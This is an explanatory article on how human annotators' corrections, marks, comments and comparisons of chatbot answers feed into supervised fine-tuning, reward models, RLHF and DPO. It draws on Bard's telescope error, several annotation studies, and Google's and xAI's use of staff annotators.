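# Human Correction of Language Model Answers and Its Use in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

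## How a corrected answer enters a model's training

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs that produce text. The companies that build these models pay people called annotators to rewrite bad answers or to pick the better of two answers. The companies then train the model further on these rewrites and choices. The best-known way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict human judgments and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Correcting answers is a separate activity from RLHF, and a correction can enter a model's training with or without it.

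### A wrong answer about a telescope

Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 in *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023), which included a short animation of Bard. In the animation, a user asked which new findings from the James Webb Space Telescope would suit a nine-year-old, and Bard replied with three bullet points, as The Verge reported in *Google’s AI chatbot Bard makes factual error in first demo* (2023). Two of the points, about "green pea" galaxies and galaxies 13 billion years old, were correct according to Howell's *James Webb Telescope question costs Google $100 billion* (2023).

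The remaining point falsely credited Webb with the "very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system", as quoted in *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023). The Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first picture of such a planet (an exoplanet), 2M1207 b, in 2004, and Webb did not launch until December 2021. Another year of observations confirmed that 2M1207 b was a planet, according to NASA's *2M1207 b* (2010). Google's shares fell nearly 8% after Reuters reported the mistake.

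The claim is about one word away from the truth. In September 2022 NASA (2022) announced that astronomers had for the first time used Webb to take a direct image of an exoplanet, a gas giant named HIP 65426 b. Bard's answer had "the very first" where "its first" would have been right. An annotator could repair the sentence with a small edit:

> Webb took its first picture of a planet outside our solar system in 2022.

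Or the annotator could rewrite the whole point for the child who is going to hear it:

> In 2004 a telescope in Chile took the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. In 2022 Webb photographed another, a giant ball of gas much heavier than Jupiter.

Both versions are true, but a picky annotator would still object to them. The parent asked for new discoveries, and astronomers had discovered HIP 65426 b in 2017 with the telescope in Chile; Webb only photographed it. Perhaps the point should be replaced with a different one. Whoever writes the annotators' instructions has to decide how far a correction should go. Google soon had to write such instructions because it asked its own employees to rewrite Bard's bad answers, as Goodwin reported in *Googlers urged to help improve Bard, its AI chatbot*.

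### What pretraining leaves undone

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it computes a probability for each token that could come next. To produce an answer, the computer picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product, with one factor for each token given the prompt and the answer so far:

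$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π stands for the model. Suppose the answer so far ends with "Webb took". The model might give "its" a probability of 0.3 and "the" a probability of 0.5 as the next word, and the word it samples can determine whether the parent gets a true sentence.

The probabilities first come from pretraining. Developers run the model over an enormous body of existing text and adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model picks up a great deal of knowledge this way, but not the habit of answering. Given the parent's question, a freshly pretrained model may continue with a list of further questions, since many web pages contain such lists. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute this problem to a mismatch between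 the objective of predicting the next token of a web page and the objective of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Another problem is that the text a model imitates contains errors. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should have information about the misconception, but should not repeat it as true in half of its answers on the subject. Bard's mistake may have a similar origin. NASA headlined its announcement "Webb Takes Its First-Ever Direct Image of Distant World", which becomes Bard's claim if the word "Its" is dropped. This is a guess, and because Bard also drew on information from the web, according to Pichai, the error could equally have come from a page it retrieved.

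Developers deal with these shortcomings in post-training, which is everything they do to a model after pretraining. RLHF is one part of post-training (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

### What an annotator can supply

Faced with the telescope question, an annotator could do any of the following.

| Type of feedback | What the annotator does | Telescope example |
|---|---|---|
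| Demonstration | Writes an answer from scratch, without starting from the model's | Three new points for a nine-year-old |
| Correction | Edits or rewrites the model's answer | Changes "the very first pictures" to "its first pictures" |
| Comparison | Judges which of two or more answers is better | Prefers an answer about galaxies alone to the one with the false claim |
| Mark or comment | Highlights the faulty words, or says what is wrong with them | Highlights "very first", or notes that a telescope in Chile got there in 2004 |

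Like a demonstration, a correction gives the developer a complete good answer. The developer also has the bad answer that the person corrected, so they can see which words the person chose to change.

A comparison records only which answer the annotator preferred, without a reason or a better answer. Its great advantage is that people find it easy to make. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that one of the core intuitions behind the method is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. An annotator who has never heard of 2M1207 b could not have written the correction above, but might still notice that one answer is sensibly cautious and the other makes a suspiciously grand claim.

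Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown to the annotator. Suppose one answer contains Bard's error, and another contains the same error and also misdates Webb's launch to 1990. The annotator should choose the answer with the single mistake. That comparison is accurate, but the preferred answer in the data still contains the false claim about the first picture.

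Marks and comments fall in between, because they locate or explain the fault but someone else has to repair it. Lambert lists feedback on individual tokens and written feedback among the alternatives that developers have explored less because, although they give a richer signal, they complicate data collection.

### Training on a target answer

The simplest use of a correction is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training that makes a model more likely to produce given target answers. Training always works by pushing down some number, the loss, through many small changes to the weights. For SFT the loss on one target answer is

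$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where θ stands for the weights. The more probable the model makes the target answer, the smaller the loss. Token by token the arithmetic is easy to follow: if "its" has a probability of 0.3 at the decisive place, that token adds 1.20 to the loss, and if training lifts the probability to 0.9, it adds only 0.11.

This formula treats corrections and demonstrations alike, as target answers. Training on the corrected telescope answer raises the probability of every token in it, including those in the two galaxy points that were already correct in Bard's answer. The calculation doesn't include the wrong answer or the fact that a person changed only one phrase. A developer who wants to use that information needs a method that uses both answers as input.

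### Learning to score answers

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Developers usually make one from a copy of the language model after SFT, altered at its output end so that it gives a number instead of probabilities for the next token. They train it on preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt with a label on the better one, and the loss for one pair is

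$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where *r* is the score, the subscript *w* marks the winner and *l* the loser. The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1: a difference of 0 becomes 50%, and a difference of 2 becomes about 88%. That probability is the reward model's prediction that a person would choose the winner.

Suppose the reward model gives 1.5 to a telescope answer that discusses only galaxies and −0.5 to the answer with the false claim, a difference of 2. If the annotator chose the answer about galaxies, the loss is 0.13, and training changes the scores little. If the annotator chose the other answer, the loss is 2.13, and training moves the scores towards each other. Training on thousands of pairs produces a reward model that agrees with the annotators more often than not.

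The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score would not change the predictions, so a score has no natural zero and no threshold above which an answer counts as true. It estimates what the annotators would have preferred, so an answer can score well despite errors they failed to notice.

### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward: a program acts, receives a number, and changes so as to receive higher numbers in future. In RLHF the language model produces an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. In the papers of 2022 and 2023 the algorithm was usually proximal policy optimization (PPO). The goal is to maximize

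$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the model's answers. The right-hand term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref, which is normally the model after SFT. The penalty is based on the ratio of each answer's current probability to its probability under π_ref. It is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over the answers the model now gives. An answer that is now ten times as probable contributes 2.3. If β, which sets the penalty's strength, is 0.1, this lowers the answer's score by 0.23, so a small gain in score does not justify a large change in behavior.

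The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the language model could learn to produce strange answers that happen to score highly. Rafailov and colleagues give this as a reason for the penalty, and add that it keeps the model's answers varied when they might otherwise collapse into a single high-scoring reply.

All this takes at least two models and a training loop that constantly generates new text. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around much of it, which they called direct preference optimization (DPO): training on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. The penalized goal above has an exact solution on paper, and turning that solution round expresses the reward through the language model's own probabilities:

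$$\hat r(x, y) = \beta\,\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big]$$

(A leftover term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt.) DPO puts this quantity into the reward model's loss in place of *r* and adjusts the language model itself. Training then widens the gap between the better and the worse answer, each measured against the starting model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as far simpler to implement and more stable to train than RLHF. However, plain DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas the reinforcement learning step keeps generating and scoring new answers.

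### Answers that nobody has read

SFT on the corrected telescope text makes the model more likely to give that text in response to that question. The weight changes will also affect its replies to similar questions, quite possibly for the better, but the training does not check them.

A reward model trained on many human judgments can score answers that no person has seen, to questions that no annotator considered. This makes the reinforcement learning step possible. When Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI's InstructGPT, that step used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the reward model scored every answer.

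The scores are extrapolations, however, and they can extend the wrong pattern. Suppose that annotators hurry through hundreds of astronomy answers and tend to pick the livelier one, preferring "the very first pictures" to "its first pictures". A reward model that learns this preference will give superlatives higher scores, and reinforcement learning will then make them more common in answers to every question about telescopes. The annotator who looked up the 2004 photograph fixed only one sentence, but anyone can check why that sentence is right.

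In standard RLHF, people judge answers by comparing them and don't have to rewrite them. Rafailov and colleagues describe the usual sequence, in which the model first goes through SFT and then produces two answers to each prompt. A person picks the one they prefer, and these choices are used to train a reward model, which is then used in reinforcement learning. Corrected answers can be used before the comparisons begin, as target answers for SFT. They can also form preference pairs, with the corrected answer preferred to the original, for training a reward model or for DPO. A developer could also fine-tune a model on corrected answers without ever using reinforcement learning.

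A preference pair made by correction is slightly unusual because a person wrote some or all of the preferred answer. Lambert reports that preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related model ("on-policy" data), but acknowledges that the need for this is not well documented. If on-policy data does work best, the size of a correction matters as well as its accuracy. A full rewrite for a nine-year-old leaves hardly any of the model's own text, unlike a change from "the very first" to "its first".

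## Choosing what to ask of people: rewriting, marking, commenting or comparing

An annotator can correct a few answers in an hour or compare a larger number. To choose between the two methods, a developer needs to know how much a model learns from each correction or comparison, as well as how long each takes.

### Information and effort

A comparison between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it supplies at most one bit of information. If an annotator instead marks the faulty words in a 50-word answer, there are 2⁵⁰ possible results, or up to 50 bits. Real marks supply far less than that, because most words are fine and faulty words tend to come in groups, but the gap is still wide enough to explain why researchers keep looking for alternatives to comparisons. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes written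 comments as richer than a score and cheaper than a complete demonstration. An AI judge wrote the critiques in its experiments, so the experiments did not measure what a person's comments cost or how much they help.

Some of the extra information is worthless. If an annotator correcting the telescope answer also changes "took" to "captured", the developer learns only about the annotator's taste from that change. To find out whether a richer label is worth the extra time, someone has to collect several kinds of label, time the annotators, and train a model on each kind.

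### Correcting and marking translations

*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) compared correcting with marking in machine translation. Ten native German speakers, most of them students of translation or interpreting, worked on English sentences from TED talks that a small neural network had translated into German. Each person corrected 100 translations, marked the wrong words in another 100, and chose sentence by sentence whether to correct or mark a further 100.

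Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, or 42 seconds longer on average. It also took 0.6 clicks and keystrokes per character, compared with 0.03 for marking. The fivefold difference in time is less than one order of magnitude, and the twentyfold difference in clicks and keystrokes is not much more than one. These measurements don't support the claim in Kreutzer and colleagues' conclusion that marking required "several orders of magnitude" less effort.

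They then trained the translation model further. The corrected translations served as target answers, as in ordinary SFT. For the marked translations they gave every word a weight δ, which was 0.5 if the annotator had left the word alone and −0.5 if the annotator had marked it as wrong. In the notation used for SFT above, the loss is

$$L_{\text{mark}} = -\sum_{t} \delta_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

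Suppose an annotator marks "the" as wrong in "Webb took the very first pictures", and the model had given that word a probability of 0.5. The word adds −0.35 to the loss. If training lowers that probability to 0.1, the word adds −1.15, so the loss falls. The calculation doesn't include the right word, "its". Making "the" less probable may make "its" more probable, but it may do the same for every other word that could stand there.

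Kreutzer and colleagues scored the results with three automatic measures. One of them, BLEU, measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human reference translation. The model's BLEU score was 23.9 before this training. Training on all the corrections (about 1,000 sentences) raised it to 24.6, and so did training on a similar number of marked sentences. Training on a fifth of the corrections, roughly as many as the annotators could have made in the time they spent marking, raised it to only 24.1.

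So for the same effort, marks scored better than corrections on both BLEU and TER. TER counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, so lower is better, and marks scored 57.4 against 57.9. On METEOR, the model trained on marks and the model trained on a fifth of the corrections both scored 44.2, while the model trained on the full set of corrections scored 44.7. Three bilingual raters compared a sample of new translations with those of the original model. They preferred the new translation 49.1% of the time after training on the full set of corrections and 43.0% of the time after training on marks. The tie on BLEU probably makes marks look a little better than they are.

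Two control experiments make the result harder to interpret. Random marks gave 24.1, so the human marks contained some useful information. But Kreutzer and colleagues also tried ignoring the positions of the marks and corrections. They kept only the share of words in each sentence that the annotator had marked or changed, and gave every word in the sentence the same weight. This gave 24.5 for marks and 24.6 for corrections. The purpose of marking is to show which words are wrong, yet that information hardly mattered on this test. The model seems to have learned mostly from the difference between good and bad sentences.

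### Over-editing, and errors that survive correction

The annotators left 273 translations (26%) untouched when marking, but only 3 (0.3%) when correcting. The original translations were of similar quality in both sets, so the task apparently affected how many sentences the annotators found acceptable. Overall, they changed more than twice as many words as they marked.

Part of the gap comes from the limits of marking, since annotators can't highlight a missing word. The rest comes from over-editing, in which annotators change text that was already adequate. For "It was a thick forest", the model had produced *Es war ein dicker Wald*, but *dicker* means thick as in a thick book or a fat man. An annotator rightly replaced it with *dichten* ("dense"), but also changed *Es war* ("it was") to *Es handelte sich um* (roughly, "what we are dealing with is"). A model trained on this correction learns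 the unnecessary change along with the useful one.

The opposite failure, leaving a mistake in, is more worrying. One talk mentioned software called "cadnano", which the model rendered as "Caboano", and the wrong name was still there after correction. In another sentence, the model turned a speaker who studies the chemistry of today's ocean into someone who looks at the ocean's chemistry today. The annotator rewrote the sentence but kept the misreading. Kreutzer and colleagues call this the "telephone game" effect, in which a mistake that reads smoothly passes into the corrected version while the annotator attends to more obvious faults. Bard's claim about the first exoplanet picture also read smoothly, and an annotator could have simplified all three bullet points for a nine-year-old without noticing the mistake.

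One possible remedy is to show annotators where to look. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed negations and altered numbers, in machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. Professional translators then corrected the texts. Those who saw suspect passages highlighted fixed 16–20% more of the planted errors than those who saw no highlights. Translators into Italian edited more than twice as much text with highlights as without, while translators into Dutch edited about a third less. There were only three translators for each type of highlight in each language, so individual differences could explain much of this contrast. Most of the translators said afterwards that the highlights had not helped them find errors.

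Annotators agreed more about corrections than about marks. Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.54 for corrections and 0.20 for marks. When people were given the same sentence again later, their agreement with their own earlier work was 0.82 for corrections and 0.52 for marks. These figures measure agreement on how much of each sentence people marked or changed, not whether they chose the same words. Agreement can also be high when everyone over-edits, rewriting nearly everything.

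When the annotators could choose between marking and correcting, they marked 62% of the sentences, although 60% of the annotators said they generally preferred correcting. The rule they most often described was to mark a wrong word but to correct the sentence when something was missing or in the wrong order.

### Comments, rewrites and labels for a chatbot

A chatbot that searches the web can make mistakes at more steps than a translation model. It may search for the wrong thing, find the right page but use the wrong part, or write a poor reply from good material. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) designed their experiment in *Learning New Skills after Deployment* around these different errors.

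For the FITS dataset, crowdworkers chatted with Meta's chatbots about practical tasks such as finding child-friendly resorts in the Bahamas. They marked each reply good or bad. If it was bad, they commented on what was wrong, chose the cause from a list, and supplied the matching correction, which could be a better search query, the relevant passage from the search results, or a rewritten answer. The conversation then continued from the corrected point, so one bad reply did not ruin the rest. In the training data from the first round, all 38,523 replies have a good/bad label, but only 6,601 have a rewritten answer.

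Xu and colleagues used this feedback to train two chatbots of about three billion weights each, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR. New conversations with crowdworkers then gave the share of replies that people found good:

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Rewritten answers | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Good/bad labels (DIRECTOR method) | 37.8% | 55.5% |
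| Corrections to the faulty component | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Component corrections and good/bad labels (DIRECTOR method) | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Corrections to the faulty component worked better than rewritten answers for both chatbots, by 4.5 percentage points for SeeKeR and 1.7 for BlenderBot 2. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to SeeKeR's design. SeeKeR writes out the knowledge it takes from the search results before composing a reply, so a passage chosen by a crowdworker can serve directly as a training target for that first step, which BlenderBot 2 lacks. After training on component corrections, BlenderBot 2's share of replies with a bad search query fell from 12.1% to 8.4%, but the share that used the search results badly rose from 18.6% to 20.8%.

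Rewritten answers and good/bad labels rank differently for the two chatbots, and DIRECTOR's design helps explain why. DIRECTOR gives the language model a second output, which estimates whether each possible next token belongs in a good reply. It combines this estimate with the token's ordinary probability when choosing the next token. Good/bad labels train the second output. They steer the chatbot away from bad replies without showing it what a better reply would have been.

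Rewritten answers improved BlenderBot 2 more than labels did (7.1 points against 4.6), but labels improved SeeKeR more (6.2 against 2.9). Xu and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The most likely reason is that SeeKeR was better to begin with. About half of its replies were already good, so labels often only had to steer it towards a reply it could already produce. Reranking, in which the chatbot generates several replies and a model trained on the labels picks one, followed the same pattern. It did better than rewritten answers for SeeKeR (53.7%) and worse for BlenderBot 2 (36.1%). Xu and colleagues note that reranking depends on at least one of the replies being good.

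The stronger chatbot, SeeKeR, may also have had less to learn from the crowdworkers' rewrites. Xu and colleagues measured how closely the chatbots' replies matched the wording of crowdworkers' answers on new topics. Training on rewritten answers raised this score for BlenderBot 2, from 15.3 to 17.0, but lowered it for SeeKeR, from 20.8 to 19.5. The larger number of good/bad labels can't explain the reversal by itself, because both chatbots had the same pool of feedback. The differences between methods could also be partly due to chance, since Xu and colleagues tested each method for significance only against the untrained chatbot.

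If this explanation is right, the case for rewritten answers gets weaker as models improve, unless the people who write them are better than the model. Current models are far stronger than either of these.

### Getting more out of a comment

Comments gave the worst results for SeeKeR and worse results than rewritten answers for BlenderBot 2, partly because of the training method. Xu and colleagues trained the chatbots to produce the comment itself, with a signal that it was not an ordinary reply. A chatbot trained this way learns, for example, to predict that a user will complain about a change of subject, which only indirectly teaches it to keep to the subject.

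Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, found a better use for the same comments. They kept only 20% of the good/bad labels and rewritten answers, to imitate a public chatbot whose users seldom give such feedback (users of BlenderBot 3 rated about 5–6% of its messages). They then trained a separate model to turn a bad reply and the comment on it into a corrected reply. After training on these machine-written corrections and the remaining human feedback, BlenderBot 2 gave good replies 41.9% of the time, or 45.5% with DIRECTOR. Training on only the rewritten answers in the 20% sample gave 39.4%. The difference isn't due to the comments alone, because the training data also included replies that a classifier had judged good.

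Some comments were too vague to use. "You are talking nonsense!" is good evidence that a reply was bad, but it doesn't show what a better one would be. A user who objects to a sudden change of topic and asks to go back to talking about fruit has nearly supplied the correction. Shi and colleagues automatically filtered out the vaguer comments and kept about 62% of the cases. A developer who is paying for comments can instead ask people to say what the answer should have contained.

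### Marks that a model turns into rewrites

Shi and colleagues had to train a separate model to write the corrections. A more capable language model can rewrite its own answer once an annotator has pointed out the faults. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, December 2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion weights.

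Annotators read a demanding question, a source document and two long answers by the model. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons such as "too wordy" or "factually wrong", and then chose the better answer. The model used the feedback on each answer to rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, from beginning to end. Each new version forms a preference pair with the version before it. An answer with five disliked passages therefore yields five pairs, in which the two texts differ mainly where the annotator saw a fault.

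Annotators needed 455 seconds for a pair of answers when they marked passages as well as comparing, 9% more than the 419 seconds they needed when they only compared. Kreutzer's annotators had to read one sentence, so typing made up much of the work of correcting it. CH-Wang's annotators had to read several pages before they could judge anything, but could then highlight the faults quickly. A developer who asks only for a comparison of long answers therefore pays for all that reading but doesn't collect most of what the annotators learn from it. Lambert's point that richer feedback complicates data collection still holds, but here it added little time.

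CH-Wang and colleagues trained several versions of the model, and four people made 263 comparisons between the versions' answers to 40 new prompts. The results are on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds in favor of the higher-rated version.

| Training data | Elo rating | Difference from the top model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
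| Human comparisons of two answers | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Original answer and version with one passage rewritten | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original answer and version with all disliked passages rewritten | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Every step of the rewriting | 1634 | (top model) |

The top model leads the one trained on comparisons by 169 points, which means that people should prefer its answer about 73% of the time. The interval is very wide, though, running from 51%, which is close to chance, to 81%. In 2,898 comparisons by an automated judge, the lead was 253 points, with an interval from 207 to 291. That makes a real advantage more likely, if the judge's judgments can be trusted.

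The intermediate steps added little. The model trained only on the original and fully rewritten answers did nearly as well as the top model, and the difference could easily be due to chance. CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their procedure produces preference pairs more than nine times as fast as plain comparison, but they rightly warn against judging it by the number of pairs.

A rewrite probably helps because it can keep what was good in the original answer and change only what was bad, whereas the preferred answer in an ordinary comparison often has faults of its own.

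The experiment was small, covering 277 annotated answers and a single 8B model, and CH-Wang and colleagues say they don't know whether the method would improve frontier models. Plain DPO sometimes failed on the nearly identical pairs. The experiment also had no group of annotators who rewrote the answers themselves, so it doesn't show how much quality a developer loses by having the model do the writing.

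Annotators' agreement was negligible on the exact passages to highlight but moderate on the comparisons (0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance). CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the different highlights don't show real disagreement, because nobody had to mark every fault and an annotator might well accept a colleague's marks as reasonable. That seems fair when the marks are instructions for a rewrite, but the low agreement would be a problem for anyone who wanted to measure quality by counting marks.

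The method also depends on the model's ability to act on a mark. *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024), a pilot study, found that a language model asked to correct its own translations left the mistakes in place because it classed the translations as correct. When people marked the wrong words, the number of edits to those words doubled, and nearly 70% of the edits were right. Models have improved a lot since then, but someone should still read a sample of the rewrites.

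### The same amount of time for each kind of feedback

In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) made the fairest comparison of different kinds of feedback, because they gave each kind the same amount of time. They asked 21 professional designers to give feedback on web pages that a language model had coded. Each designer spent ten and a half minutes on each of four tasks: choosing the better of two pages, commenting on a page, drawing boxes on a page and attaching a comment to each (sketching), and correcting a page directly in design software. A language model then revised the pages to follow the comments and sketches, so that these, like the direct corrections, produced pairs of pages from before and after the changes.

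As a check on quality, six researchers looked at pairs of pages without knowing which one the designer had favored.

| Task | Pages or pairs completed | Researchers agreed with the designer | Effect of training on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing | 1,063 | 49.2% | None, or slightly worse |
| Commenting | 152 | 57.3% | None, or slightly worse |
| Sketching | 181 | 63.6% | Best model |
| Correcting | 64 | 76.1% | Better than the original |

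The designers made 4.8 comparisons a minute, while a single correction took them almost three and a half minutes. Yet the model improved with 64 corrections but not with over a thousand comparisons. Agreement on the choice between two pages was 49.2%, about what random choices would produce.

The test was somewhat unfair to comparisons because Wu and colleagues had already removed the worst pages with an automatic filter, so designers often had to choose between two pages of similar quality. Agreement would have been higher with an obviously broken page in each pair, but the model would have learned less about good design from the labels. The same six researchers also judged the final models, although they didn't know which model had made which page.

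Sketches worked better than plain comments because designers drew boxes that showed the language model where to make changes. Both contained written criticism, and the model made the changes in both cases. Comments without boxes tended to be general, and the model struggled with requests such as improving the "information hierarchy" of a page. Sketches also worked better than direct corrections, which Wu and colleagues attribute to having almost three times as many sketches.

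People don't always describe what went wrong for them. In *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens of 24 people as they used AI-generated websites, and also asked them for written comments. An AI system listed the problems it found in the recordings. A coding agent then repaired the websites using either the comments or the lists, and Li and colleagues trained the original models on the repaired versions.

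In October 2026 they reported mixed results from training on written comments. For one model, the share of tasks a test agent could complete on its new websites rose from 83.7% to 86.4%, but for the other it fell from 78.8% to 75.5%. Training on the recordings raised the share for both models, to 90.8% and 84.8%. Human judges also liked the websites from the recording-trained models best, though by margins too small to rule out chance. The recordings yielded 585 problems, while the users wrote only 341 comments, so the amount of feedback may account for some of the difference.

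### Matching the request to the error

None of these experiments covers every kind of feedback, and most used models much weaker than today's. The choices below are therefore a starting point for a pilot with a few dozen answers, in which the developer watches for the signs in the last column.

| Kind of error | What to ask for | Why | Sign that the choice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong name, number or date | A small edit, with a source for the fact | The annotator supplies the right fact in a few keystrokes | A second reader still finds false statements in corrected answers, like "Caboano" |
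| Several faulty passages in a long answer | Marks with reasons, which the model uses to rewrite the passages | Reading takes most of the time, and marks added only 9% in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues | The rewrites keep the fault or add new ones |
| Missing content or a confusing order | A correction, or a comment that says what to add or move | Annotators can't highlight words that aren't there | Comments are as vague as "You are talking nonsense!" |
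| A bad search query or misused search results | A better query, or the relevant passage | This did better than rewritten answers for both chatbots of Xu and colleagues | Errors shift to another component, as in BlenderBot 2 |
| A fault in layout or appearance | A box around the fault with a comment, or a direct correction | The box tells the model where to make the change | The new version looks different but no better to other designers |
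| Uneven quality from a model that often answers well | Good/bad labels or comparisons | The model can already produce good answers and needs help in choosing them | Annotators agree no more often than chance, or most pairs contain two bad answers |
| An answer with nothing worth keeping | A full rewrite or a demonstration | Comparing bad answers doesn't show the model a good one | Annotators also rewrite answers that other people find acceptable |

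## Employees, contractors and crowdworkers: quality and cost

A correction can improve a model only if its writer knows something the model got wrong. Such people used to be easy to find. The crowdworkers who talked to BlenderBot 2 in 2022 needed no special training to notice when it changed the subject. Today a developer who wants legal answers corrected has to find a lawyer, and even correcting the telescope answer requires someone who knows about exoplanets or is willing to look them up.

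The developer can ask its own employees to correct the model's answers, or hire contractors, usually through a vendor that recruits and pays them. It can also post short paid tasks on an open online platform for crowdworkers to complete.

| | Employees | Contractors | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Whatever the staff happen to know, unless the company hires annotators for a field | The vendor can recruit for a field, such as law or physics | Mostly general knowledge |
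| Familiarity with the product | High | Comes from written guides; some don't know whose model they are training | Low |
| Speed of feedback to researchers | They can ask and tell researchers directly | Questions go through managers or chat channels | Little contact beyond the task itself |
| Confidentiality | Company systems and an employment contract | A contract and sometimes monitoring software, but the same person may work for rivals | Weakest |
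| Ability to grow | Limited by headcount and by other work | Thousands of people on one project | Large numbers for short tasks |
| Price | High per hour | Very wide range, from about $24 to $400 an hour in advertisements | Usually low, often per task |

Price per hour is the easiest of these to look up and probably the least informative, because it doesn't reflect how many of the corrections are good.

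### Google's employees and Bard

On 15 February 2023, nine days after Google announced Bard, its vice president for search, Prabhakar Raghavan, emailed staff to ask for help with the chatbot's bad answers and included a page of dos and don'ts. Google wanted employees to try Bard on topics they "understand well" and rewrite the wrong answers, because "Bard learns best by example". CNBC saw the email, and both Breen (2023), in *Google Employees Have to Fix Bard’s Bad Responses After ‘Botched’ Rollout*, and 9to5Google's *Google asking employees to help train Bard by rewriting wrong answers* relay its contents.

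The rewrites had to be polite, casual and approachable, in the first person, and neutral in tone. Employees were not to make presumptions based on race, gender, religion, politics and the like, or to write as if Bard were a person with emotions or human-like experiences. In the telescope answer, for example, they could write "I can tell you about a planet that Webb photographed" but not "I got goosebumps when I saw this picture." Such rules matter because a model trained on the rewrites learns the annotators' style as well as their facts.

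If Bard gave legal, medical or financial advice, or said something hateful or abusive, Google told employees to click thumbs-down and leave the answer to the Bard team instead of rewriting it, according to ForkLog's *Google employees asked to fix Bard’s inaccurate responses*. That was prudent, since an engineer rewriting an answer about drug doses would be guessing. It also meant that general staff wrote no corrected answers in the fields where wrong ones do the most harm.

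The reward for taking part was a "Moma badge" on the employee's internal profile. The "top 10" contributors from Google's Knowledge and Information organization would also get to give Raghavan feedback directly. 9to5Google doesn't explain how Google would pick those ten. Choosing them by number of rewrites would have encouraged people to hurry, contrary to the instructions.

Torres (2023) reported in *Google CEO Asks for Help With AI Chatbot Bard in Leaked Memo* that Pichai had asked staff for two to four hours of their time. If 10,000 employees had each given three hours, the 30,000 hours would have been enough for 100,000 corrections at 18 minutes apiece, including a colleague's review. But engineers have other work to do, and their corrections would probably have been excellent on subjects they know well, such as Python, and thin on others, such as nursing.

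It is unclear how much Google gained from the real exercise. The company did not comment on the email, and none of these accounts covers how many employees took part, how many rewrites Google kept, or how it trained on them. The line about learning by example suggests SFT, though Google could also have made preference pairs from the rewrites or used the thumbs-downs as labels. The exercise was also meant to test how well Bard handled many users at once. To measure the effect of the rewrites, Google would have had to train two otherwise identical versions of Bard, one with the rewrites and one without.

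### Annotators on the payroll

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, employed full-time annotators for its chatbot Grok and called them AI tutors. They were the company's largest team until the evening of 12 September 2025, when xAI laid off at least 500 of them by email, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. That was about a third of the annotation team. Just before the cuts, xAI had made staff take skills tests that were supposed to determine their future roles, according to The Decoder's *xAI cuts 500 jobs*.

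The people who lost their jobs were mostly generalists. xAI told them in the email that it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions" (quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, 2025). The next day the company announced that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, hiring in science, finance, medicine and other fields.

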